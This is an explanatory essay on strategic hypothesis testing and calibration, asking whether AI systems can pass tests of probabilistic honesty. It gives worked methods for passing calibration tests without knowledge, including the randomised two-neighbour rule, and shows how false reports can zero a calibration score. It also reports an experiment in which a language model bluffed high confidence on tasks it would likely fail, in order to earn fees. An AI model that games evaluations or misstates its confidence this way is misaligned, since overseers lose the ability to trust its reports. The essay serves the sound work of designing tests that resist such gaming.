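# Can a strategic AI system pass any test of its probabilistic honesty?

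## Testing a forecaster's probabilities

A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance of a recession next year. Weather services, economists and election analysts publish these forecasts, and people now ask AI systems for them too, sometimes about the world and sometimes about the system's own work, such as the chance that a piece of code will run. Since the late 1990s, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied which tests a forecaster can pass while knowing nothing about the events. Olszewski (2015) describes this field as "strategic hypothesis testing" in *Calibration and Expert Testing*. An AI system might also pass a test without knowing anything about the events, or it might know the odds and state different ones.

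If a model gives a single event a 10% chance and the event happens, that doesn't refute the model, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) opens with the same puzzle, using a 25% chance of rain. A theory that rules out an event is refuted if the event happens. But as Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) observe in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, probabilistic theories commonly give every outcome some positive probability, so no observation flatly contradicts them.

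The checker can collect many outcomes. If a model gave 10% to each of 200 unrelated events and 90 of them happened, almost any standard would count this against the model. But low probability alone cannot be the standard, because every particular sequence of 200 fair coin tosses has the same tiny probability, whether it is a jumble or 200 heads in a row. Somebody has to decide in advance which improbable patterns count against a theory, and that decision defines a statistical test. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) adds the complication that the whole literature addresses, which is that the forecaster may have studied the test.

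### How a test works

In the standard setting, one outcome occurs in each period, either 1 (rain, a correct answer, a recession) or 0. The *process* is the true probability law that generates the outcomes, and the probabilities in each period may depend on all earlier outcomes. Before the first outcome, the *forecaster*, a person or an AI system, gives the *tester* a *theory*, which is a complete set of forecasts, one for every possible history. A theory about three days of rain contains seven forecasts: one for the first day, two for the second (after rain and after a dry day) and four for the third. Only three of the seven can be compared with outcomes, because only one history occurs.

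In the notation of Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, a path s is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and a theory P is a probability measure over paths. After the first t outcomes, which they write s_t, the theory's forecast for the next period is

P(s_t followed by 1) / P(s_t).

A test is a function T(s, P) that returns 1 if the theory P passes on the path s and 0 if it fails. The paths on which P passes form its acceptance set A_P, and the rest form its rejection set.

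A test can go wrong by failing a forecaster who reported the true process (a type I error) or by passing one who reported something else (a type II error). A test *passes the truth* with probability 1 − ε if

P(A_P) ≥ 1 − ε for every theory P.

Whatever the process is, a forecaster who reports it then fails with probability at most ε. Taken alone this is cheap, since a tester could get it by passing everybody. The test also needs some power to reject, and here the literature parts from textbook statistics. A textbook asks how often a test would reject some particular false theory. In this setting the false theory comes from someone who knows the test and may choose the theory by lot. Let ζ (zeta) be the lottery over theories that the forecaster uses. The test is *manipulable* with probability 1 − ε if some ζ satisfies

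ζ({P : T(s, P) = 1}) ≥ 1 − ε for every path s.

The randomness comes from a different source in each formula. In the formula for passing the truth, the theory is fixed and the process generates the outcomes at random. In the formula for manipulability, the outcomes can be arbitrarily unfavorable, and the only randomness comes from the forecaster's own lottery, whose odds the forecaster has set. Both parties can therefore predict the verdict before any data arrive, so there is little reason to run the test.

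Pomatto gives an example small enough to check by hand. The tester writes down a benchmark theory Q, waits n periods, and passes the forecaster if the forecaster's theory gave the observed outcomes a higher probability than Q did. In other words, the likelihood ratio of theory to benchmark must exceed 1. Let n be 10 and Q a fair coin, so that each of the 1,024 possible histories has probability 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one history at random, declares it impossible, and spreads its probability over the rest, which now have 1/1,023 each. This theory beats the benchmark on every history except the one it excludes. The forecaster passes with probability 1,023/1,024 whatever happens, and has learned nothing about the process. (The test is poor in the other direction too. If the process really is a fair coin, a forecaster who reports a fair coin ties with the benchmark and fails.)

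Better tests have the same weakness. The calibration test compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. It passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities, but Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that it is manipulable. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to every *prequential* test that passes such a forecaster and ends within a fixed number of periods. A prequential test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. In the three-day example, it uses three of the seven numbers, so two theories that agree on those three get the same result. Most everyday evaluation is prequential, because an AI system that answers one question each morning never produces the other four numbers.

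These results assume the forecaster knows the test, but keeping it secret does not necessarily prevent manipulation. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a lottery over known tests. If each of those tests passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, so does the lottery. The forecaster does need some idea of what is in the lottery, since no single strategy manipulates every prequential test, as Olszewski and Sandroni note.

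Non-manipulable tests exist, but non-manipulability only requires that, for every lottery ζ, there is at least one path on which the forecaster runs a real risk of failing. Olszewski and Sandroni, who constructed such a test, expressly do not claim that an uninformed forecaster is likely to fail it.

### Two adversaries

Pomatto, like most of this literature, treats a forecaster as either a true expert, who knows the process and is willing to report it, or a strategic forecaster, who knows nothing and wants to pass. An evaluator of AI systems can't safely assume that a forecaster who knows the process will report it honestly, so there are two adversaries to consider, the strategic forecaster and an expert who misreports.

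The *uninformed forecaster* has no knowledge of the process and tries only to appear informed. For example, a language model might give daily probabilities that drug trials will succeed, without any knowledge of the pharmacology. It can still use the fact that the evaluator will compare its probabilities with the success rate, so it chooses each one by a randomized rule that takes account of its record so far.

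The *informed misreporter* knows the odds, or has a real belief about them, and states something else. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes an experiment that produced one. The researchers told a language model its true probability of completing each task, and the model earned a fee whenever a simulated user saw its stated confidence and delegated the task. On tasks it would probably fail, the model reported high confidence 56% of the time. That average covers 100 settings of the game, including 36 in which no report could have changed the model's earnings. In the settings where the paper's theory predicts constant bluffing, the rate was 72%.

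A second experiment had the model answer multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimate its own chances of being correct. When asked outside the game, the model was already overconfident. Its average confidence was 82%, but only 73% of its answers were correct. Inside the game, the gap grew from about 10 points to 19, and the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers fell by half. Arghal and colleagues gave the model a reason to misstate its confidence, so their figures measure how it behaves when it has such a reason, not how often deployed systems have one.

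The theorems on manipulable tests concern uninformed forecasters, but they also apply to informed forecasters who misreport, because a forecaster who knows something can ignore it and play the uninformed strategy. Passing a manipulable test is therefore evidence of neither knowledge nor honesty. However, an informed misreporter may still pass a test that is not manipulable. An uninformed forecaster risks failing such a test on paths it cannot foresee, whereas an informed misreporter knows which paths are likely and only needs a false theory that passes on those.

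The uninformed strategy guarantees a pass, but nothing in the theorems lets the forecaster choose what the tester will come to believe. In the coin example, the forecaster passes by announcing something very close to the tester's own benchmark, even if it would have preferred to announce something else. A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on one day in five, will fail a calibration test in the long run. Strategic forecasts can stay far from the true odds, as Olszewski and Sandroni stress, so the tester may end up badly misinformed, but not necessarily in a direction the forecaster chose.

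*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows how far a forecaster can influence a tester's actions while staying calibrated. The forecaster benefits from what the tester does with the forecasts and faces a heavy penalty for failing the calibration test. If it knows the process that generates the outcomes, and that process is stable, it can group days with different odds and announce their average, but it cannot announce odds more extreme than the true ones. In one example, a financial platform knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. The platform gains when users stay unsure and spend longer on the site, but it also gains reputation from forecasts close to 0% or 100%. For suitable weights on these two motives, its best calibrated policy is to announce 15% and 85%. It would prefer to announce 0% and 100%, but those forecasts would not be calibrated.

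An uninformed forecaster can pass the same test, but an informed one can secure a larger payoff by misreporting. When the unknown process is a well-behaved Markov chain, in which the next outcome depends only on the last few, the uninformed forecaster can guarantee itself roughly the payoff it would get by announcing the long-run average every day.

Most of the theorems do not address whether a false forecast does any damage. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* notes that the literature does not specify how a tester benefits from learning the forecaster's type or the process. Echenique and Shmaya consider the damage in *You won't harm me if you fool me*. Their decision maker starts with her own theory and tests the forecaster's. The test passes true theories, and it passes a false one only if adopting it in place of hers would do no substantial harm, so she can be fooled often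 without losing much.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Honesty, accuracy and calibration are easy to confuse. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the first two for language models. Honesty compares a statement with the speaker's belief, and accuracy compares the belief with the truth. For probabilities, the truth is the odds in the process that produces the outcomes. Calibration compares statements with observed frequencies. A forecaster's 70% forecasts are calibrated, for example, if it rains on 70% of the days that received them.

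A weather process from Jain and Perchet shows how they can differ. Each day has an 80% probability of repeating the previous day's weather, so the true chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. In the long run, it rains on half of all days. The table compares three invented forecasters predicting this weather.

| Forecaster | Believed chance of rain (after rain / after a dry day) | Stated chance | Frequency of rain at each stated number | Accurate | Calibrated | Honest |
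|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but wrong | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% | 80% / 20% | No | No | Yes |
| Calibrated but uninformative | 50% / 50% | 50% every day | 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate but insincere | 80% / 20% | 60% or 40%, partly by lot | 60% / 40% | Yes | Yes | No |

The insincere forecaster stays calibrated by mixing two forecasts. After a rainy day it announces 60% two times in three and 40% otherwise, and after a dry day it does the reverse. The chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one, so it rains on ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60% of the days when the forecaster announces 60%.

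The tester sees only the stated chances and the frequencies. The honest but wrong forecaster does worst on those, although a user who noticed that it exaggerates could correct for this and learn more from it than from a flat 50%. Foster and Vohra make the same point with outcomes that alternate between 0 and 1. Forecasts that alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 in step with the outcomes fail calibration but still convey more than a constant 0.5. A worse problem with the flat 50% is that a forecaster who knew the true odds and hid them would leave exactly the same record as one who honestly knew no better, so no test based on statements and outcomes can tell the two apart.

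Ren and colleagues asked language models about facts that can be looked up, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, they found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). Someone testing forecasts can't look up the correct probabilities, because they never appear in the data.

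### What a belief could be

Judging whether a statement is honest also requires a belief to compare it with, and it is not obvious what counts as an AI system's belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, but acknowledges that the concept has no operational meaning when researchers cannot tell what the system assesses as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that claims about a model's internal beliefs are difficult to establish at best, and that for current language models there may be no fact that settles them.

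*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the probabilities a language model computes are for the next token, or fragment of text, and that turning them into confidence in a proposition takes further work. Ren and colleagues instead infer belief from behaviour. They count an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. On a behaviourist reading, a degree of belief is only a summary of such responses. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that researchers usually mean something stronger, an internal state that helps to cause what the model does.

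In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting a language model's internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, meaning that the model draws on the state when it produces its output. They look inside the model partly because the usual method for learning what people believe doesn't work on it. People can be paid under a rule that earns them the most, on average, for reporting what they actually believe, but a language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it.

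The theory of testing takes as given which forecaster knows the process and which knows nothing. An evaluator who applies one of its theorems to a language model has to establish by other means which kind of forecaster the model is.

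## The calibration test

To run a calibration test, the tester groups the days by the forecaster's stated chance of rain, then compares each stated chance with the share of days in that group on which it rained. The table shows this comparison for 100 invented days.

| Stated chance | Days | Rainy days implied | Rainy days observed | Observed frequency | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 6 | 15% | 2 |
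| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 26 | 65% | 6 |

The gaps add up to 8 days, and 8 divided by 100 gives a calibration score of 0.08, which is the average distance between a stated chance and the frequency that went with it. In symbols, suppose the forecaster states the chance p on n(p) of T days, and it rains on r(p) of those. The total error is

Σ |r(p) − p × n(p)|, summed over every p that the forecaster used,

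and the score is the total error divided by T. A practical test sets a tolerance for the score after a fixed number of days, while the theorems mostly concern what happens to the score as the days go on. The formula treats 69.9% and 70% as unrelated forecasts, and a number that the forecaster uses only once tells the tester almost nothing. Testers therefore usually hold the forecaster to a grid, meaning a short list of permitted values such as the multiples of 10%.

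### Honest forecasters and feedback

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) showed that a forecaster who states the true chances ends up calibrated, whatever process generates the outcomes. On days when the true chance of rain is 70%, the error (outcome minus forecast) is 0.3 if it rains and −0.7 if it stays dry, which averages zero given everything that happened before. The errors therefore mostly cancel over many days. Over 10,000 days with a true chance of 50%, the number of rainy days typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, or half a percentage point.

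Dawid stated the theorem in terms of belief. A coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities obey the axioms of probability and who updates them on evidence, expects to be well calibrated. Dawid thought this damaged the theory of coherence. One problem is that a forecaster with a hopeless model of the weather is just as sure of passing the calibration test as one with a good model.

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, point out that without this feedback a coherent forecaster does not always expect to be calibrated. Suppose an evaluator asks an AI system 100 questions in one batch, and all of them depend on whether a recession starts next year. The system honestly gives each a 50% chance. Either all 100 events happen or none do, so its score is 0.5 either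 way.

### No deterministic rule is safe

For any fixed rule that turns the past into today's forecast, some sequence of outcomes makes the forecaster fail the calibration test. Oakes (1985) and Dawid (1985) both proved this. In the argument, an opponent, conventionally called nature, chooses the weather and can work out each forecast in advance because the rule is fixed. Nature sends rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. It therefore rains on every day with a 30% forecast, which is off by 0.7, and on no day with a 60% forecast, which is off by 0.6. Every forecast is off by at least 0.5, so the calibration score never drops below 0.5.

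In Oakes's own, milder version, it rains with some other probability f(a) whenever the forecast is a, so the frequency of rain on those days converges to f(a) instead of a. In both versions, there is a sequence on which a coherent Bayesian who was certain of being calibrated is not.

### Randomising between neighbours

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) avoids the problem by letting the forecaster randomize each forecast, and so proves that the test can be manipulated. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that journal editors repeatedly rejected the paper without sending it to referees, saying that the result could not be true, and that it appeared seven years after the technical report.

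The original algorithm had a very long proof. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a closely related algorithm with a short proof. Its forecaster only ever randomises between two neighbouring values on the grid, so the randomness affects only the last digit of the forecast. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) simplifies the algorithm again. This version works as follows.

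1. For each value on the grid, compute its error so far, which is the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast minus the forecast itself. A value not yet used has an error of zero.
2. If some value has an error of zero, state it.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values where the lower has had too many rainy days and the upper too few. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0% can only err through too much rain and a forecast of 100% only through too little.
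4. Choose between the two by lot. The lower value gets the probability |upper error| / (|lower error| + |upper error|), and the upper value gets the rest.

This example applies the rule to a grid of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with the forecaster choosing the lowest value whenever several have zero error. Nature knows the rule and the odds but not the draw, so it follows its earlier strategy as well as it can by sending rain when the average forecast under those odds is below 50%. For the random draws, the forecaster reads the decimals of π in pairs (14, 15, 92, 65) and states the lower value if the pair is smaller than the percentage chance of stating that value.

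| Day | Options and their odds | Forecast | Weather | Rainy days at that forecast | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% for certain | 0% | Rain | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25% for certain | 25% | Rain | 1 of 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 50% for certain | 50% | Dry | 0 of 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 75% for certain | 75% | Dry | 0 of 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 100% for certain | 100% | Dry | 0 of 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 25% (odds 0.4) or 50% (0.6) | 25% | Rain | 2 of 2 | 0.79 |
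| 7 | 25% (0.4) or 50% (0.6) | 25% | Rain | 3 of 3 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 25% (0.4) or 50% (0.6) | 50% | Rain | 1 of 2 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 50% for certain | 50% | Dry | 1 of 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 25% (0.18) or 50% (0.82) | 50% | Rain | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

For the first five days the forecasts are predictable, and nature makes each one wrong by at least a half. The total error after day 5 is 4 days. Once the lottery starts, nature can add little to that total. It is 5 days after day 10, and if the game went on to day 1,000, the expected total would be between 6 and 7 days, which gives a score below 0.01.

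The odds on day 6 show why. At that point 25% has been too low by 0.75 and 50% has been too high by 0.5. Rain would make the record of 25% worse and the record of 50% better, and a dry day would do the opposite. To see the balance, multiply each value's past error by the new error it would make today, and weight by the odds:

- if it rains, 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075;
- if it stays dry, −0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075.

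The expected damage is therefore the same whatever nature chooses. The remaining 0.075 is proportional to the distance between neighbouring values, so a finer grid shrinks it. Foster and Hart prove that on any sequence the expected score eventually falls to at most half a grid step, which is 0.125 on this coarse grid and 0.005 on a grid of whole percentages. They suggest "backcasting" as a better name than forecasting, since the forecaster predicts nothing and only repairs its record.

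### The minimax proof

In 1995, Hart found a different proof that uses no explicit rule. He fixed the number of days T and a grid of N values, and treated the test as a finite game in which nature picks the weather and the forecaster picks the forecasts, aiming for a low score.

Suppose first that the forecaster knew nature's strategy, including any randomization. It could then compute the true chance of rain each day and state the nearest grid value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to its score. Chance variation in the weather adds at most ½√(N/T) on average, which is also at most 1/(2N) once T reaches N³. So the forecaster can keep its expected score at or below 1/N against any strategy it knows.

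Von Neumann's minimax theorem completes the proof. In a finite game between two players with opposed interests, who may both randomise, a player with a good reply to every opposing strategy also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. This isn't true in general. Hence there is one randomised way of forecasting that keeps the expected score at or below 1/N whatever nature does. A thousand days are enough for a score of 0.1. The proof shows that the strategy exists but not how to construct it.

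Tightening the tolerance until only experts pass does not work, because an uninformed forecaster can guarantee a score no worse than that of an honest expert who rounds to the same grid and faces the least favourable process. A tolerance strict enough to exclude the uninformed forecaster would also exclude the expert for some processes.

### Timing and leaks

All of this depends on Nature choosing the weather before it learns which forecast was drawn that day. Nature may know the forecaster's rule, the full record and even the odds of drawing each forecast. But if it sees the forecast first, the strategy of sending rain when the forecast is below 50% works again, and drawing the forecast by lottery doesn't help. People, unlike real weather, respond to forecasts. A project team that reads a 20% chance of meeting its deadline may hire more staff, which changes the odds.

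A small change to the score removes the difficulty. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, pool nearby forecasts, with weights that fall gradually as the forecasts get further apart. In their example, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. The ordinary score is terrible, but the smooth score is close to perfect because the pooled record is 90 rainy days out of 300, or exactly 30%.

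A deterministic rule can pass a smooth calibration test even if nature sees each forecast before choosing the weather. Suppose nature sends rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise. If the forecaster alternates between 50.01% and 49.99%, the weather alternates too, and half the days are rainy. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic rule succeeds against every strategy while looking back over only a fixed number of recent days. Banning randomness therefore doesn't prevent a strategic forecaster from passing a test that uses a smooth score.

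### How quickly the error falls

Theorists measure the speed by how the total error grows with T. If the total grows more slowly than T, the score approaches zero.

For about 25 years, the best guaranteed bound on total error was of order T^(2/3). Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, describes one way to achieve it. With m values on the grid, rounding adds about T/m to the total, and the forecaster's imperfect control over m separate records adds about √(mT). A finer grid lowers the first and raises the second, and the two are roughly equal when m is about T^(1/3). Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, the total error is about 10,000 days and the score is about 0.01.

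Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) were the first to beat this, in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They related the problem to a game on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell. The other may erase minus signs to the left of it and plus signs to the right, and must then write a plus or a minus in the cell. Roughly speaking, a cell is a narrow range of forecasts, and its sign records the direction of the errors there. Erasing a sign corresponds to offsetting an old error with a new forecast, so the signs left at the end correspond to error that the forecaster could not offset. Dagan and colleagues found a strategy that leaves few enough signs to bring the exponent below 2/3, though they did not say by how much.

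*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives an exponent of 0.66294. Over a million days, that lowers the bound from 10,000 to about 9,500, so the improvement is of theoretical interest for now. The proof by Dagan and colleagues also relied on the minimax theorem and gave no efficient algorithm. Zhang supplied one, but its running time grows roughly as T^3.5, which means tens of billions of steps for a thousand days. A forecaster who only wants to pass the test would do better with the two-neighbour rule.

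There is also a limit to how well any forecaster can do. If the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, chance alone produces a total error of order √T for a forecaster who says 50% every day. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to T^0.54389, or about 1,800 days in a million. Their lower bound holds even when nature ignores the forecasts altogether, which is the normal situation when an evaluator draws up a list of questions. The true exponent lies somewhere between 0.544 and 0.663. (These bounds concern forecasters who know nothing. One who knows the odds can sometimes bring its score all the way to zero by misstating them, as Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, illustrate.)

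*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) settles the question for smooth calibration. It proves that nature can force a smooth error of order √T on any forecaster, which matches the best known guarantee. The paper also cites a deterministic rule, due to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, whose forecasts always lie within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated sequence. Over a million days, that is an average change of at most about 0.2 percentage points per forecast.

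### Checking chosen subsequences

A tester might respond by looking for patterns that the overall frequencies hide. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that alternates between two dry days and two rainy ones. A constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on the odd days alone and on the even days alone. But it always rains after two dry days in a row, so a tester who looked only at the days right after two dry ones would find that it rained on all of them, against a forecast of 50%.

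Each of these checks is a *checking rule*, which uses the outcomes so far to determine whether the next day counts. The tester then requires calibration on the days that count. A stricter kind of rule also uses the forecast, and might pick out the even days with a forecast below 50%.

Lehrer showed in 2001 that an uninformed forecaster can pass any countable list of checks based on outcomes, and Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended this in 2003 to checks that also use the forecasts. A countable list can include every checking rule that a computer program could carry out, and a single forecasting scheme passes them all on every sequence. The uninformed forecaster can therefore pass a check for the pattern of two dry and two rainy days, as long as that check is on the list.

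The forecaster can't pass every conceivable check, because there are uncountably many. Foster and Vohra explain that passing a countable list of checks means that at some distant date the forecasts will agree with the past, whereas passing all checks would mean that they also agree with the future. For that, the forecaster would have to learn the process.

The guarantee for a countable list holds only in the long run, so extra checks may still give the tester more time to catch an uninformed forecaster. Machine-learning researchers study a related demand called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of several overlapping groups, such as patients of different ages. One approach is to run separate copies of a calibrated rule for different groups. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) notes that combining the copies fails to achieve the best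 rate available without groups, even if the number of groups grows only as fast as the logarithm of T. With more groups, an uninformed forecaster therefore needs more days to be safe, but so does an honest one, because its record in each group is shorter and noisier.

### What calibration is still good for

People who act on forecasts have good reason to want them calibrated. In Foster and Hart's example, a traveller hears the local forecast in an unfamiliar city. If it is calibrated, she can apply her own rule, such as carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, without studying the forecaster's habits. A more cautious traveller can use 20%. They also describe a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than its uncalibrated forecasting model suggested. When a calibrated and much more accurate model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team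 stopped correcting for the old model's error.

A calibrated forecaster may still be uninformative. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), rainy and dry days alternate. A forecaster who says 50% every day has an average squared error of 0.25, while one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% has an error of 0. Both get a perfect calibration score of zero, so a tester who wants to reward knowledge also needs to measure squared error.

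The test does catch forecasters who aren't trying to beat it. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's study of expert predictions between 1985 and 2005, in which optimists gave a 65% chance to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. A poor score over a long series is evidence that the stated numbers were not the true odds, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster was dishonest or just wrong.

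The test is easy for an evaluator to run because it needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, though on Hart's figures it takes about eight times as many questions to halve the guaranteed error. Publishing the test removes most of what a pass could have shown about an AI system's knowledge, at least where the system sees how earlier questions turned out. To detect strategic forecasting, Foster and Hart suggest checking whether a forecaster's current errors tend to offset its past ones. An evaluator could go further and ask an AI system the same question several times, each time with a different invented record of past results. A system that used the two-neighbour rule would change its answer with the record, but so might an honest system that had learned from its record that it was overconfident.

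The evaluator could also withhold the outcomes until the end. The two-neighbour rule can't work without them, and a system that doesn't know roughly how often the events occur will probably fail. But honest forecasters also lose their guarantee when outcomes are withheld, as with the 100 questions about one recession. Withholding outcomes is therefore reasonable only if the evaluator has grounds to think that the events are largely independent of each other. Even then, a system that knows the overall frequency can pass by repeating it.

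## Calibration scores that reward misreporting

An uninformed forecaster can get a low calibration score by choosing new forecasts that offset its past errors. A forecaster who knows the odds also gets a low score by reporting them, but seldom a perfect one, because the observed frequencies differ from the odds by chance. This forecaster can score better than an honest one by misstating a few probabilities to cancel those differences.

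Machine-learning researchers call the calibration score from the previous section the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. For T forecasts, Gokul and colleagues write it as a weighted average of the gaps between stated chances and frequencies:

ECE = Σ (n_p / T) × |f_p − p|, summed over every stated probability p,

where n_p is the number of times the forecaster stated p, and f_p is the frequency of the event on those occasions.

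### Repairing bad luck

Suppose T is 300 and the forecaster knows how the outcomes arise. The first 100 are tosses of a fair coin, the next 100 are certain to be 0, and the last 100 are certain to be 1. An honest forecaster states 50%, then 0%, then 100%. Only the coin tosses can add to its ECE. The number of ones in 100 tosses differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so its expected ECE is about 4/300, or 0.013.

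Suppose the coin gives 54 ones. A strategic forecaster sees this before the second block begins and states 50% for eight of the outcomes it knows will be 0.

| Stated chance | Honest: times stated | Honest: ones | Honest: gap | Strategic: times stated | Strategic: ones | Strategic: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 54 | 4 | 108 | 54 | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

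The eight false reports bring the ECE from 0.013 to exactly 0. If the coin had given 46 ones, the forecaster would have stated 50% on eight of the certain ones instead. The forecaster can always bring the ECE to 0, since even 100 ones in a row would take only 100 false reports to balance. Anyone who relied on the forecasts would be worse off, because on eight occasions they would have prepared for an event the forecaster knew to be impossible. Unlike the ECE, the average squared error gets worse, rising from 0.083 to 0.090.

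The same incentive exists in settings less contrived than the example with 200 certain outcomes. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) studied smooth calibration error, which pools nearby forecasts. They showed that whenever outcomes are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total error over T outcomes grows like √T, while some strategic forecaster keeps its total error down to a power of log T.

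### Stating the average

A forecaster can make repairs only if it sees outcomes as it goes along. In a *batch*, it answers every question before learning any outcome, so it cannot adjust its answers in response to luck. It can still get a better calibration score by misreporting than by reporting the probabilities it believes.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which each event's true probability is drawn uniformly from between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster states a different number each time, so each number is compared with a single outcome. The gap between the two is always at least 1/3, and the forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has that number compared with the average of all the outcomes, which gives an expected ECE of about 0.04 with 100 questions. A forecaster who always says 0.51,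 slightly above the true average, also scores far better than the honest one.

Hartline and colleagues also prove that, under every calibration measure in use before theirs, a forecaster never increases its error by replacing all its forecasts with their average, whatever the outcomes. This is true of ECE because it adds up the absolute errors of separate groups of forecasts, and merging the groups lets positive and negative errors cancel.

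Testers usually put nearby forecasts into bins so that each record is longer, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 questions and ten bins, an honest forecaster's expected error is about 0.03, compared with about 0.01 for one who always says 50%. The number of bins can also determine which of two systems looks better. Lu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier trained on different subsets of the same data. Under the ordinary binned error, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed when they changed the number of bins from 2,000 to 5.

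The same weakness affects tests of language models that state a confidence in each answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has an ECE of zero if it always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports ECE together with average squared error and a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The problem can arise without any intent to deceive, because a developer who picks the version of a model with the lowest ECE may pick one whose stated confidence omits information the model has about which answers are likely to be right.

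### Truthful, complete and sound

A calibration measure is *truthful* if, for every process that might generate the outcomes, no strategy has a lower expected error than reporting the true probabilities. Under such a measure, even a forecaster that is mistaken about the process minimizes the error it expects by reporting what it believes.

Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve, since a measure that gives everybody zero is truthful. A useful measure must also be *complete*, so that the expected error of calibrated forecasts shrinks to zero as the number of forecasts grows, and *sound*, so that the expected error of miscalibrated forecasts doesn't. Average squared error is truthful and sound but not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25 no matter how many tosses there are. It is a proper scoring rule, one of a family of truthful scores that measure more than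 calibration.

### A truthful measure for batches

Hartline and colleagues found the first calibration measure that meets all three conditions in a batch. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error. The tester picks a cut-off q at random between 0 and 1 and sorts the forecasts into those below q and those at or above it. In each bin, the tester adds up the errors (forecast r minus outcome y) and squares the total. The measure is the average over all possible cut-offs of

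[(Σ (r − y) over forecasts below q)² + (Σ (r − y) over the rest)²] / T².

To see why this is truthful, take any group of forecasts. If the outcomes are independent and event t has true probability p_t, the expected square of the group's total error is

(Σ r_t − Σ p_t)² + Σ p_t(1 − p_t).

The first term is zero for an honest forecaster. The second is the noise from chance, which doesn't depend on how the forecaster groups the events, because the variances of independent events add up. One hundred fair coin tosses contribute 25 whether they are in one group or two groups of 50. But splitting them raises the total expected absolute error from about 4.0 to 5.6, or 2.8 for each group of 50, which is why ECE favors a forecaster who merges groups.

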